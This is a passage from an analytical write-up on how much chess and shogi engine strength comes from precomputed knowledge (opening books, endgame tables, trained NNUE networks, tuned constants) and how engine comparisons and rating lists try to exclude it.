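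Giving Stockfish a book still left the two engines with different opening preparation. AlphaZero had no book file, but its network had learned from millions of games that began at the starting position, and the common openings came up many times in those games. A tester can remove Stockfish's book but not AlphaZero's opening knowledge, because removing that would also damage the rest of what the network learned.

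### Computed books in shogi

Opening books have developed further in computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The board therefore doesn't empty as it does in chess, and programmers have less to gain from endgame tables.

*将棋AIの進化と最前線*, a set of slides by Shiba (芝) and Noda (野田) on the progress of shogi programs, describes how the source of book moves changed. In the early 2010s, developers typed in moves or extracted them from games played by professionals and by programs on a public server. Later in the decade, they generated books from self-play and applied minimax to the scores at the ends of the stored lines. In the early 2020s, programs began to correct their books automatically, deleting lines that lost in self-play and extending those that won. By then, computation done before the game had largely replaced human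 play as the source of book moves. The account is informed by competitive experience, as Noda's team won the 2024 World Computer Shogi Championship.

Shiba and Noda write that an opening book saves time, makes up for errors in the evaluation, and steers the game towards favourable positions, but they give no Elo figure for any of these benefits.

Tournament results offer only a hint. Takizawa (2024), in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)*, found that the first player won 57.9 percent of the decisive games in the finals of the five championships up to 2024, compared with 48.9 percent in the five up to 2013. An Asahi Shimbun story, reprinted as Hiru News' *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*, puts the figure at 83.9 percent for the May 2026 final. Eight programs play only 28 games in a final, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large jump.

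Deep computed books could have this effect if their makers had found ways to keep the first-move advantage, but so could better search and evaluation. Neither Takizawa nor the newspaper attributes the change to books, and the figures don't separate the causes. A match between two copies of a leading shogi program, one without its book, would measure the book's contribution far better than another decade of tournament results.

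### Is the effect small and shrinking?

hippke, who considered the influence of opening books small, also suspected in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that it had diminished as engines got better, but gave no test for either claim. As a general statement, "small" is wrong, given the 90 Elo in the Brainfish test and the still larger gaps in Canbaz's tournaments. It is a reasonable description of a broad book when games start from varied positions several moves in.

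The evidence that the advantage from opening books is shrinking is mixed. Canbaz's tournaments show no clear decline before Stockfish adopted a neural network. The best book beat no book by 141 Elo in 2016, 111 in 2019 and 137 in 2020. In a 2022 event with Stockfish 15, the best book finished only 9 Elo above no book, about the size of the statistical error. But that event limited books to the first eight moves and favoured those with varied openings, so it excluded the long, narrow lines that had done best before. These rules could explain much of the drop.

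The rising share of draws is a better reason to expect smaller gains. Draws made up 51 percent of the games in the 2016 event and 91 percent in 2022. In a later contest with books of at most one megabyte, Canbaz's *SedatChess* reported 94 percent draws with a neural-network engine and 83 percent with an engine without one. In *Stockfish 17.1*, Jouni Uski matched that version against Stockfish 17 from a standard set of openings, and 391 of the 400 games were drawn. Even if one side had won the other nine, its lead would have been only 8 Elo. To gain more than that, a book would have to create winning positions that the engines don't reach by themselves, and it has fewer chances to do that against a strong engine.

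The advantage of precomputed analysis should also shrink as the engine gets more time per move. A thousand seconds of analysis is 5,000 times as long as an engine gets at a fifth of a second per move, or about 12 doublings of thinking time. At three minutes per move, it is less than six times as long, or about two and a half doublings. Laskos warned against converting doublings to Elo points at a fixed rate, because the gain per doubling varies.

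Direct tests of this are weak. In the 2019 thread, Javier Ros played Brainfish with its book against Leela without one. Brainfish's score fell from 60 to 54 percent when the time control rose from 5 minutes to 25, and from 51 to 48 percent when Leela had a newer graphics card. Each match had only 50 games, too few to establish drops of that size. Ros also ran no matches without Brainfish's book, and Leela may have made better use of the extra time.

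Laskos estimated how much the opening matters, without testing a book. Stockfish led Cheng, a weaker engine, by 272 Elo in games that started from balanced positions three moves in. Laskos attributed 54 Elo of that lead to moves 1 to 12 and 90 to moves 13 to 24. Better play in the opening therefore matters, but less than better play just after it. This helps explain why a book that follows good lines into the middlegame can gain more than one that stops at move eight.

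Hardware speed has the same effect as thinking time, so hippke's claim is least reliable for Christiano's match on an old computer. Three minutes of thinking on a processor a thousand times slower equals about a fifth of a second on a modern one. A book made with modern computers would again be some 12 doublings ahead of the engine's own search, as in the fast games where Brainfish gained most. This advantage did not affect the results of hippke's matches, which used no books.

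## How much of a learned evaluation is bought with modern computers?

The neural network has added far more to Stockfish's strength than endgame tables have. It was worth about 90 Elo when the developers merged it in August 2020, and they later estimated its advantage at about 250 Elo. Part of the gain comes from a clever way of running a network on an ordinary processor, which could be devised without a large computer. Another part comes from training data, much of it from the volunteers of Leela Chess Zero, whose self-play games have taken something like 300 years of chip time. No published experiment has measured how much each part contributes.

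### How NNUE scores a position

Yu Nasu invented NNUE in 2018 for shogi, and other programmers later moved it to Stockfish. The name is the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse.

Each input is a true-or-false statement about a king and one other piece, such as "White's king is on g1 and a black knight is on f4". There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of other piece (five types in two colours). That makes about 41,000 inputs for White's king and as many for Black's. At most 30 in each group are true at once, because a game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings.

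The first layer stores a list of 256 numbers for every input, according to the wiki article *Stockfish NNUE*. To evaluate a position, the engine adds up the lists for the inputs that are true. This gives 256 totals for White's king and 256 for Black's, and three much smaller layers turn the 512 totals into a single score. The first layer holds more than 99 percent of the network's numbers.

The engine rarely has to add up all 30 lists from scratch. Doing so at every position would make a network this size too slow for a chess search. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, one input in each group switches off and another switches on, so the engine subtracts one list from the old totals and adds one. That takes 512 additions and subtractions per group instead of 7,680. A capture requires subtracting one more list. Only a king move forces the engine to rebuild a whole group, since every fact about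 that king has changed. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) credits this incremental updating with letting an engine evaluate millions of positions in one search.

The engine also uses whole numbers instead of decimal fractions. It keeps the first layer's totals in 16 bits and does most of the later arithmetic in 8 bits, so a weight of 0.37 might be rounded to 24/64 and stored as 24. The rounding slightly reduces accuracy, but it lets a processor with suitable vector instructions add 16 or 32 of these numbers in one step.

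To train the network, a programmer needs positions with scores attached. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, describes the usual method. An engine analyses positions from existing games or self-play deeply, and the programmer adjusts the network until the score it produces without searching is close to the engine's. The improved engine can then rescore the positions for another round of training. *Chess AI* (2021) calls the result a "search depth multiplier", because the network's score for a position already reflects some of what a search from there would have found.

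Later networks are larger. Stockfish 14 had 45,056 inputs per king and 520 totals for each, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In May 2023 the developers raised the totals from 1,024 to 1,536. Xu (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230531-0651*, credits a colleague's suggestion to try bigger networks now that the training data had improved. Better data made a design change worthwhile, which is one reason the effects of data and design are hard to separate.

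### The network against the handcrafted evaluation

For a while Stockfish contained both evaluations and a switch between them, so its developers could compare them with the same search. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reports that in August 2020 the network version gained 92.77 ± 2.1 Elo in 60,000 games, which means scoring 63% of the points. Those games used one processor thread and gave each side ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. With eight threads and twice the time, the gain was 89.47 ± 2.0 Elo in 40,000 games.

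These figures already account for the time spent running the network. An engine using it typically examines about half as many positions per second, so its evaluations had to be good enough to make up for searching fewer positions.

The handcrafted evaluation was still somewhat useful because it was fast. Later that month the developers began using the network only in positions where material was fairly balanced, and the old evaluation elsewhere. This made the engine up to 10 percent faster and added another 20 Elo. Version 12, released soon after, beat version 11 by at least 174 Elo in a tournament between releases, though its search had changed too.

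Stockfish's developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo weaker than the neural networks, according to the project's documentation. The gap would probably have been smaller with the best possible handcrafted evaluation, because programmers had spent the previous three years improving the networks and adjusting the search to suit them, and had given the old evaluation little attention.

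Uski (2023), in *Stockfish don't need tablebases. Is reason this?*, compared Stockfish 15.1 with and without its network, and removed the effect of speed by having both versions search 20 half-moves deep. Uski reported that the version with the network was about 100 Elo stronger from endgame positions, but didn't give the number of games. The network may help more in other phases of the game.

### What the idea is worth

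Incremental updating needs no preparation compute. The Stockfish developers measured its contribution by switching it off in a development version from August 2023, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The engine's speed fell 46 percent, from about 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions a second, and it lost 67.55 ± 9.5 Elo in games of 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds per move.

It would be wrong to subtract these 68 Elo from the 90 Elo of 2020 and attribute the remaining 22 to training, because the 2023 network had a much larger first layer and so depended more on incremental updating. A team without this shortcut would also have chosen a smaller network and lost less than 68 Elo. NNUE also includes other ideas, such as the choice of inputs, which is the subject of Lombardo's thesis, *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (2024).

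The algorithmic ideas and the training also contribute little without each other. An engine that incrementally updates a network with random weights would run fast but play very badly, and trained weights would lose much of their advantage in a slow implementation. Because the ideas and the training multiply each other's effect, the share of the gain assigned to each depends on which one the tester removes first.

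Modern processors also contribute after training. According to Stockfish's documentation, the network makes the engine much stronger on processors with modern vector instructions such as AVX2, which Intel introduced in 2013. A 1995 Pentium had no vector instructions and would have had to do the network's additions one or two at a time. The network's reliance on newer processors is adaptation in Christiano's sense.

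### What the training data cost

The first Stockfish networks took fairly little computation to make. Individual volunteers supplied these networks, which were trained on positions that an engine had scored with searches of moderate depth. Dietrich Kappe, who has trained several networks, wrote in the forum thread *Leela data worth +20 elo* that this older design could do well with 600 million positions. The last handcrafted Stockfish searched about 10,000 positions to reach depth 8 from the starting position, which took four thousandths of a second on a desktop processor. Depth 12 took about ten times as long. Scoring 600 million positions at these depths would therefore take roughly 700 to 7,000 core-hours, and the low end is about what the six-piece endgame tables took.

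On a processor a thousand times slower, the same scoring would take 80 to 800 years, so a 1995 team could not have built even these early networks this way. It could still have trained on far fewer positions. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) describes a chess program called FUSc#, which in 2008 improved considerably after only 119 training games. It peaked at about 2000 Elo, the level of a good club player, and its developers estimated that it needed more than 50,000 games.

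AlphaZero is at the other end of the scale. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes using 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips built for neural networks, to play the training games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the weights. The chess run took nine hours, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), and produced about 44 million games. Self-play therefore took 45,000 chip-hours, or a little under four seconds of one chip's time per game.

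No chess programmer in the 1990s could have run AlphaZero's nine hours of training. Google rated each of AlphaZero's chips at 92 trillion simple operations a second, while ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, managed about one trillion. Even if AlphaZero's chips ran at a tenth of their rated speed, ASCI Red would have taken more than 40 years to play the training games. The two machines' operations are not strictly comparable, but no reasonable correction would change the conclusion.

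Leela Chess Zero repeated AlphaZero's method on volunteers' computers. Its network plays games against itself, the project trains the network to predict their results better, and the new network plays the next batch. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 training* (2018) identifies the self-play games as the part of this cycle that takes the most computation. By June 2025, Leela had played over 2.5 billion of them, 57 times as many as AlphaZero. If each game took as much computation as one of AlphaZero's, they would have taken about 2.6 million chip-hours, or nearly 300 years on one chip. The true figure could be several times higher because Leela's later networks are larger.

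Stockfish began using this data on 14 June 2021. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) describes the new network as the first concrete result of cooperation between the two projects. The initial gain over the previous network was small, at 3.61 ± 3.3 Elo in fast games and 2.71 ± 2.4 in slower ones (JWmer, 2021, *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724*). Later networks used many more of Leela's games. In December 2022, Xu (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614*, added about 9.5 billion positions from Leela's October and November games. At Leela's usual pace of a million games a day, those two months produced about 60 million games, more than AlphaZero's entire chess training. In a preliminary test at 25,000 positions per move, the new network gained 4.7 ± 3.1 Elo.

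Fitting a network to existing data takes very little compute by comparison. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes how one Leela developer made a network of this type over a weekend for an April Fools' joke, using a few days of Leela's games and three runs of just over seven hours each. The developer was sure that experts could do better with the same data. Xu's training command for the December 2022 network used a single graphics card. Counting only Stockfish's final training run would therefore miss nearly all of the preparation compute. Xu's run also started from the previous network, so it benefited from earlier training.

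More data does not add strength at a fixed rate. In Birchfield's forum thread *Leela data publicly available for use*, Kappe described adding about 250 million self-play positions to the 300 million already used for a network called Night Nurse, which gained perhaps 10 Elo. A network trained on the self-play positions alone was about 80 Elo weaker than one trained on the original set. Kappe suspected that the cause was the random moves self-play programs make for variety, because a random blunder makes the game's result a less reliable guide to the positions before it. Adjusting one training setting cut the difference to 20 Elo. A count of core-hours leaves out the human knowledge of which positions to use, and *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* found that knowledge poorly documented.

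### Table results inside the weights

Leela's project corrects those misleading results with endgame tables, which brings information from the tables into the training data. After a self-play game, a program called the rescorer looks up every position that the tables cover. Suppose White reaches a winning six-piece ending but makes a random move and only draws. The recorded result would label White's earlier positions as draws. The rescorer changes the result to a win from the six-piece ending and, according to Leela Chess Zero, carries the correction back to earlier moves. Some of those earlier positions have more pieces than any table covers, so information from the tables reaches them too.

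Stockfish's networks have learned from data corrected this way. *Dev Builds » 20211129-1156* (VandeVondele, 2021) lists Leela games "including TB7 rescoring" (rescoring with the seven-piece tables) among the training data for a new network in November 2021. Leela had trained its own network with seven-piece rescoring by 2019, according to Leela Chess Zero's *whats going on with training* (2019). For the December 2022 network, Xu used the six-piece tables and about 600 GB, or roughly 3 percent, of the seven-piece set.

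The gain of 1 to 3 Elo in recent tests therefore measures only what the table files add to an engine that has already learned from them.

It is harder to say how much of the tables a network retains. The first layer of the 2020 network takes about 21 MB, compared with 939 MiB for the five-piece tables alone, so the network cannot hold a copy and can only learn patterns that are usually right. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested this on endings with three to five pieces. They had Stockfish 15.1 and Leela choose a move without search and checked it against the tables. Stockfish gave up the win in 1.47 percent of won positions and chose a losing move in 1.67 percent of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32 and 1.07 percent.

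Error rates were higher than the average in some endings, such as queen against rook, where Stockfish chose a losing move in 9.6 percent of the few drawn positions. Searching only 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four groups of endings where Sadmine and colleagues tried it. They set Stockfish's rating option to 2850, the highest available. If that turned on the feature that weakens the engine's play, Stockfish's error rates at full strength are lower than these.

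Low error rates don't prove that the knowledge came from tables, because a network can learn endings from ordinary games. Kappe pointed out in Uski's thread that AlphaZero never used rescoring, which corrects game results with the tables, and that Leela's networks were already good before they used it. To measure the tables' contribution, someone would have to train two networks on the same games, one with corrected results and one without, and play them against each other.

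### Handcrafted evaluations used computers too

Christiano preferred to avoid these problems by using a version of Stockfish from before August 2020. That version doesn't have the network, but its handcrafted evaluation also took a good deal of compute to prepare. Stockfish's announcement describes the evaluation's terms as "handcrafted by experts, tested and tuned using fishtest". Fishtest sends test games to volunteers' computers. When a programmer suggests a change, such as a larger penalty for a weak pawn, Fishtest plays the changed engine against the unchanged one, and the developers keep the change only if the new version wins by enough.

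Detecting a small improvement takes many games. The 60,000-game match of August 2020 had a margin of error of about 2 Elo. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so 1,000 games would have given a margin of about 16 Elo. A programmer in 1995 with one PC would have needed six weeks to play 1,000 one-hour games, and even then could not have told a 5 Elo improvement from luck. Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation accumulated many improvements of that size or smaller. Human programmers thought of them, but needed modern computers to tell them apart from the ideas that failed.

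Next Chess Move's *Add NNUE evaluation*, a copy of the developers' notes, lists four tests that they ran before merging the network. Two measured the network's gain, and two checked that the new code had not slowed the old evaluation. If a typical game lasted 60 moves and used most of its clock, the 145,024 games played for this single change took about 7,000 core-hours. Fishtest has run many more games than that, and the developers used a sample of a few million just to study how long games last.

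Fishtest can also set the numbers directly using a method called SPSA, which changes many parameters at once by small random amounts, plays games between two altered versions, and shifts the parameters towards the winner's values. The developers have since applied SPSA to the network itself, and Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240820-1859*, made a new default network from two such runs. The distinction between a handcrafted evaluation and a learned one is therefore unclear, and an evaluation written entirely by hand would have to come from a much older engine.

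### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to replace search entirely with training. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and took 8,864 days of computing, or about 213,000 core-hours. They then trained transformers to predict the scores. To play, the network scores each legal move and chooses the highest-scoring one, without examining the opponent's replies.

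The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. Memorization cannot explain this rating, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. In a separate test, the network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, though only 1.33 percent of them had appeared in the training data.

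The network's Lichess rating was lower against bots, at 2299, than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this is because people resign lost games while bots play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In their own tournament, it finished 412 Elo behind the Stockfish setting that had scored its training data. Search also helped the networks trained by self-play. When they could examine 400 positions per move, Leela's rating rose from 2418 to 2858 and AlphaZero's from 1992 to 2470.

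The network sometimes failed to make progress in completely won positions, because it rated several moves as almost certain to win and had no way to commit to one plan. When its five best moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99 percent, Ruoss and colleagues checked them with Stockfish and, if its evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's choice. The network's rating therefore includes Stockfish's help in finishing won games.

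Playing without search also takes a lot of computation. Scoring about 30 legal moves with a network this size takes more than a trillion operations. A PC that managed 100 million operations a second, a generous figure for 1995, would need over three hours per move. The network examines few positions but needs far more computation for each one than Deep Blue did, so counting positions would greatly understate the computation it uses to play. Ruoss and colleagues say their models are impractically slow.

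### New hardware or new ideas?

The commenter who brought up Go under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* thought trained networks undermined Christiano's whole experiment. The strongest engines rely on networks that nobody could plausibly train on ordinary processors, let alone on 20-year-old ones. The algorithms around them, such as Monte Carlo tree search, come from comparatively old literature, so a comparison with older engines would mostly measure better hardware.

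Chess supports the first half of this argument well. Training AlphaZero or Leela would have been infeasible in the 1990s, though the idea of a learned evaluation already existed. Sebastian Thrun described NeuroChess, a chess program with a neural-network evaluation, in 1994. But the claim "not new algorithms" is too strong. Incremental updating was new to chess in 2020 and was worth about 68 Elo in the 2023 test. The first Stockfish networks gained 90 Elo on ordinary processors, probably with a small fraction of the preparation compute that AlphaZero used.

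Christiano replied that the objection holds if research on neural networks follows different rules from other software research, but that he had seen no evidence that it does. Better network designs and training methods differ from better tree search, but he considered them related. If doubling the research doubled performance in a few other fields, he would take that as some evidence that networks would behave similarly. His reply addresses forecasting but doesn't solve the measurement problem, because a tester still has to decide whether Stockfish may use its network in a match on a 1995 computer.

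hippke added a reason why the network might help less there than one would expect. In hippke's earlier measurements, Leela's strength grew with computing power in much the same way as a traditional engine's, but slightly faster at the high end and more slowly at the low end. hippke suggested that networks may need a certain minimum of memory and so suit old machines badly. The first layer of Stockfish's 2020 network, at about 21 MB, would not have fit in the memory of most PCs sold in 1995.

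## How can precomputed knowledge be kept out of a comparison?

Testers can keep opening books and endgame tables out of a match almost completely, because engines usually read both from separate files. A trained evaluation is harder to exclude, since the newest engines cannot play without one, and tuned constants are even harder. Each way of excluding this knowledge also distorts the comparison.

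### Switching components off

hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives the settings for a match between Stockfish 14 and Rebel 6, a 1990s program by Ed Schröder. Rebel did not accept settings from the program running the match, so hippke had to put them in Rebel's configuration file.

| Setting | Rebel 6 | Stockfish 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening book | `BookOff` | None supplied |
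| Endgame tables | None | No path to any files |
| Thinking on the opponent's time | `Ponder = false` | `ponder=off` |
| Memory for examined positions | `w7`, on a scale from `w0` (2 MB) to `w9` (512 MB) | `option.Hash=128` (128 MB) |
| Evaluation | Handcrafted | Neural network, left on |

Pondering, or thinking on the opponent's time, uses compute during the game rather than precomputed knowledge, but it would spoil a match at time odds. If the old engine gets 60 minutes and the new one gets 1 minute, a new engine that ponders can also think during its opponent's 60 minutes. With equal clocks, hippke estimated that pondering is equivalent to about 30 percent more thinking time, because an engine correctly predicts the opponent's next move about 60 percent of the time.

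These settings removed the book and the tables but not the knowledge Stockfish gained from training. Version 14 had an option to turn off its neural network, but hippke's command left it on, which is the default. hippke also used default settings in a match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, so version 13 used its network too. Neither match met Christiano's condition on learned heuristics.

Switching off the opening book may also have removed knowledge that the old engine's makers had the resources to make. Jeroen Noomen, an opening specialist, advised the Rebel team on its books. If people wrote most of Rebel's book by hand, it would pass Christiano's affordability test.

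In *Question to all testers*, Walker objected more broadly to testing programs under conditions they were not designed for, arguing that nobody who entered a favourite program in a tournament for money would turn off its book, tables and learning. Graham Banks, of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer testing group, replied that a competitor wants every small advantage, whereas CCRL is trying to measure the strength of the engine itself. Banks's aim is closer to Christiano's, but an engine without its book is weaker than the product people could buy.

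### Choosing an engine from before neural networks

Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, and all earlier versions use a handcrafted evaluation instead of a neural network. Using one of these versions therefore excludes everything a network learns from its training data, including the results of endgame tables.

Stockfish still contains the constants that its developers tuned with Fishtest, their system of test games. Stockfish 8, from 2016, has three years less of this tuning than version 11, but it also lacks three years of search improvements. The developers used Fishtest to select both kinds of change, so no version has the later search with the earlier constants. They have used it since 2013, and even the makers of earlier engines probably did some tuning by computer, on a smaller scale.

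A match that uses Stockfish 11 as the modern engine also leaves out every search improvement since January 2020. A tester could include some of them by using a version between 12 and 15.1 with the network switched off, although by then the developers were adjusting the search to suit the network.

### Choosing the starting positions

An opening book is useless if the game starts beyond its last stored position. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) starts nearly all its games from positions that its organisers choose, and the two engines play each position twice with colours reversed. The chosen positions also add variety. When TCEC ran a 100-game test between leading engines without them, 88 percent of the games fell into five of the 500 categories in the standard classification of openings.

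Engines soon play different moves once the imposed book moves end. In My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 entrance league statistics* (2025), 68.3 percent of the paired games had diverged within one move of leaving the book.

Imposing an opening is less effective at removing a neural network's opening knowledge. TCEC's organisers argue that unusual positions test networks harder because training concentrates on the lines they play most often. But a network has also learned from many similar positions, and a tester cannot avoid them all.

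The organisers also use precomputed knowledge to choose the positions. Nelson Hernandez selects the openings for the leagues using a database of tens of millions of games. Noomen selects the 50 openings for the final match and checks them with leading engines. Neither competitor gains directly, because each plays both sides, but the selection affects the size of the measured gap. The normal starting position favours White by 0.15 to 0.20 pawns. In the top league, Hernandez prefers positions that put one side ahead by 0.50 to 0.80 pawns, because balanced ones would raise the share of draws towards 90 percent. With fewer draws, the Elo difference between the same two engines is larger.

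Shuffling the pieces makes ordinary opening books almost useless. In Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. CCRL's Chess960 rating list covered 556 programs and 798,482 games in *The latest CCRL update (22nd November 2025)* (2025). *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)* (Banks, 2025) also links to a list for Chess324, which keeps the kings and rooks on their usual squares and shuffles the other pieces behind the pawns separately for each side, giving 18 × 18 = 324 positions.

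Endgame tables still work after a shuffled start, and much of what a network has learned about middlegames still applies. Engines written before Bobby Fischer announced Chess960 in 1996 do not support its castling rules, but a tester could avoid this problem by choosing shuffled positions in which neither side may castle.

### Ending games by table verdict

Testers often stop a game when it reaches a position in the endgame tables and award the result found there. This saves time, but it credits both engines with perfect play from that point on. In *syzygy tablebases elo gain* (xr_a_y, 2019), forum member velmarin argued that the practice helps engines without table support and hides the difference that tables make. In the same thread, another member reported that the engine Topple gained about 25 Elo from six-piece tables. Stockfish gained roughly 16 Elo at the time, which suggests that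 some engines lose more than others by playing these endings without tables.

A 2023 contest for engines of at most 4,096 bytes gives an extreme example. An engine called 4ku had a king, queen and rook against a bare king, a position a beginner can win. *4ku 3.0* (Blass, 2023) describes how 4ku gave away the rook and then let the game end in a draw under the 50-move rule. Its opponent, ice4, won the match by 12.5 to 11.5. If the game had been scored from an endgame table, 4ku would have won it and the match would have been tied at 12 to 12.

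Adjudicating a game with endgame tablebases removes only the advantage that the tables give in playing out the ending. An engine with access to the tables can still use them in its search to steer towards a winning ending. To exclude table knowledge entirely, a tester has to withhold the tables from both engines and let them play every game to the end.

In Season 28 (2025), TCEC stopped adjudicating games with endgame tablebases. *My TCEC Experience* found that games became longer, with one lasting 284 moves. TCEC still declared a draw when both engines' evaluations stayed close to zero for long enough, and 41.3 percent of the games in one stage ended this way.

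### What the rating lists allow

The public rating lists combine these methods differently, so a forecaster who uses a series of ratings from one list also adopts its rules.

CCRL's testers disable each engine's own opening book and refuse any engine whose book they cannot disable. Both sides play from a general book of at most 12 moves, with the same amount of memory, no pondering and no learning between games. But CCRL allows endgame tables, with four or five pieces in its slower games and up to six on the blitz list that CCRL (2026) published in May. Some testers also stop games when the tables show a draw, which Kirill Kryukov, who runs the group's forum, does not support.

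TCEC also removes opening books and disqualifies any engine with a hidden one. Under its rules for Season 14, around the start of 2019, it supplied six-piece endgame tables to engines that could use them.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) lets engines use their own books. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rates version 23.4 of the engine Arasan at least 202 points above version 21.2. The testers used Arasan's own book, so any improvement in the book is part of the gain.

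Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* links to separate conditions for the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT) and includes IPON, the first engine-only list to test with pondering on. Ratings from different lists would therefore be hard to combine even if the lists shared a scale.

CCRL and TCEC don't limit the computing used to make a neural network. TCEC's Season 14 rules covered how a network was made, but only to decide whether an engine was original. At least two of the engine's three parts (the training code, the weights and the program that runs them) had to be unique.

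The International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which organises the world championship, treats opening books and endgame tables differently because of authorship. *The use of openings books* (ICGA, 2008) lets any team use someone else's endgame tables, because they contain the truth about each position and no creative input from the person who compiled them. A team that uses someone else's opening book needs the composer's written consent, because choosing the moves is creative work. Christiano's test would often do the opposite, excluding large tables and admitting a handwritten book.

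### Limiting size and memory

Organisers can also exclude large tables without inspecting the program, by limiting its size. In November 2024 FIDE and Google launched the Efficient Chess AI Challenge on Kaggle, Google's platform for programming competitions. They wanted programs that play well with limited computing power and memory, without relying on "brute computing strength and huge amounts of data".

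The FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge limited each entry to 64 KiB in size, 5 MiB of memory and one processor core. Each entry had ten seconds for the game plus a delay of a tenth of a second per move. The organisers asked entrants to forget "massive pre-computed tables and endless search trees", according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (Pope, 2024). The size limit excluded large tables, since the five-piece endgame tables alone are about 15,000 times the maximum size of an entry.

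Programmers in the thread doubted that the rules would encourage new methods. H. G. Muller expected that only conventional engines with handcrafted evaluations could win. He later said the limits were generous enough for the handcrafted version of Stockfish to enter. Richard Delorme understood the 64 KiB limit to apply to compressed source code, which would let entrants gain space by deleting comments and shortening names without changing how their programs play.

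Delorme understood the memory limit to exclude Python and the contest's own software, which would make it looser than it looked. Later in *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (2024), Uri Blass asked how much memory Stockfish would have left for its table of examined positions. Muller replied that 5 MB should be enough if someone improved Stockfish's rule for replacing old entries.

A memory limit serves one of Christiano's aims, since he wanted the modern engine to use no more memory than the old machine had. Extra memory can make a small machine much faster. Vincent Lejeune pointed to the Excel 68000, a 1987 chess computer with 16 KB for storing positions it had examined. A later model with the same processor and 128 KB was 20 to 60 percent faster in the middlegame and three to six times faster in endings with only kings and pawns.

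A useful network can be smaller than Muller allowed for in his expectation about handcrafted evaluations. In *Sable*, shubhxho describes a 2026 network that serves as an engine's entire evaluation and takes up 30,512 bytes, less than half the Kaggle limit. Nearly all of the file consists of one-byte weights, 32 for each of the network's 934 inputs. Of these inputs, 768 record which piece stands on which square. The other 166 record features that handcrafted evaluations would also include, such as passed pawns, open files and how many squares a piece can move to.

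The network with all 934 inputs beat the engine's handcrafted evaluation by 35 ± 34 Elo in 400 games, with both sides searching 20,000 positions per move. A network with only the 768 piece inputs lost to it by 165 ± 69 Elo. Making the network wider barely improved its fit to the training scores, so the small file was not limiting it.

A size cap keeps out tables but not knowledge gained through training, because more training does not make a network larger. A table needs information about every position it covers, so it grows as it covers more positions. Training changes only the values of the weights, and each of Sable's main weights takes one byte whether the network was trained on a thousand positions or a billion. When shubhxho used a search about 30 Elo stronger to rescore the training positions, the new network beat the old one by about 23 ± 16 Elo over 1,800 games and was no larger.

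Sable's training took little computation. The engine scored 3.4 million positions by searching about 6,000 positions for each, which takes about two hours on one core at 3 million positions a second. A processor a thousand times slower would need less than three months, so a 1995 team could have completed this step, though perhaps not all the earlier rounds and failed experiments. But someone could also fill the same 30,512 bytes with weights trained on billions of positions scored by a modern Stockfish. That network would fail Christiano's affordability test and still fit the Kaggle limit.

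A looser size limit allows small endgame tables. shahaman098's *Hyperion-Chess* describes an entry for a 2026 contest with a 50 MB limit. The entry combines four-piece endgame tables with a small network trained on positions scored by Stockfish.

TCEC runs a contest for 4,096-byte engines, which have no room for a substantial book or table. Their strength must therefore come mainly from search and a very compact evaluation. Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) puts that strength above 3100. The size limit does not cover everything an engine needs, however. According to kz04px's *4ku*, the smaller version of 4ku is compressed source code that a script compiles when the engine starts, so the compiler does not count towards the 4,096 bytes.

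### Scoring moves instead of games

Researchers can also grade the moves in existing games, which works even for a machine that no longer runs, such as Deep Blue. Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes how Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko did this for the world championship matches. They used the engine Crafty, searching to depth 12, to judge every move after the first 12 turns of each game.

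Regan, working partly with Guy Haworth, developed a more detailed method. The engine Rybka 3 scores nearly every legal move in a position to depth 13. A statistical model fitted to thousands of games by players rated 1600 to 2700 then converts a player's choices into an "intrinsic" rating. Regan starts at turn 9 and leaves out repeated positions and those where one side is more than three pawns ahead.

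| Program | Year | Intrinsic rating | Moves scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.7 | 1978 | 2120 ± 490 | 159 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 2850 ± 190 | 205 |
| Pocket Fritz | 2009 | 2905 ± 165 | 290 |
| Junior | 2011 | 3065 ± 120 | 311 |
| Jonny | 2015 | 2970 ± 110 | 432 |

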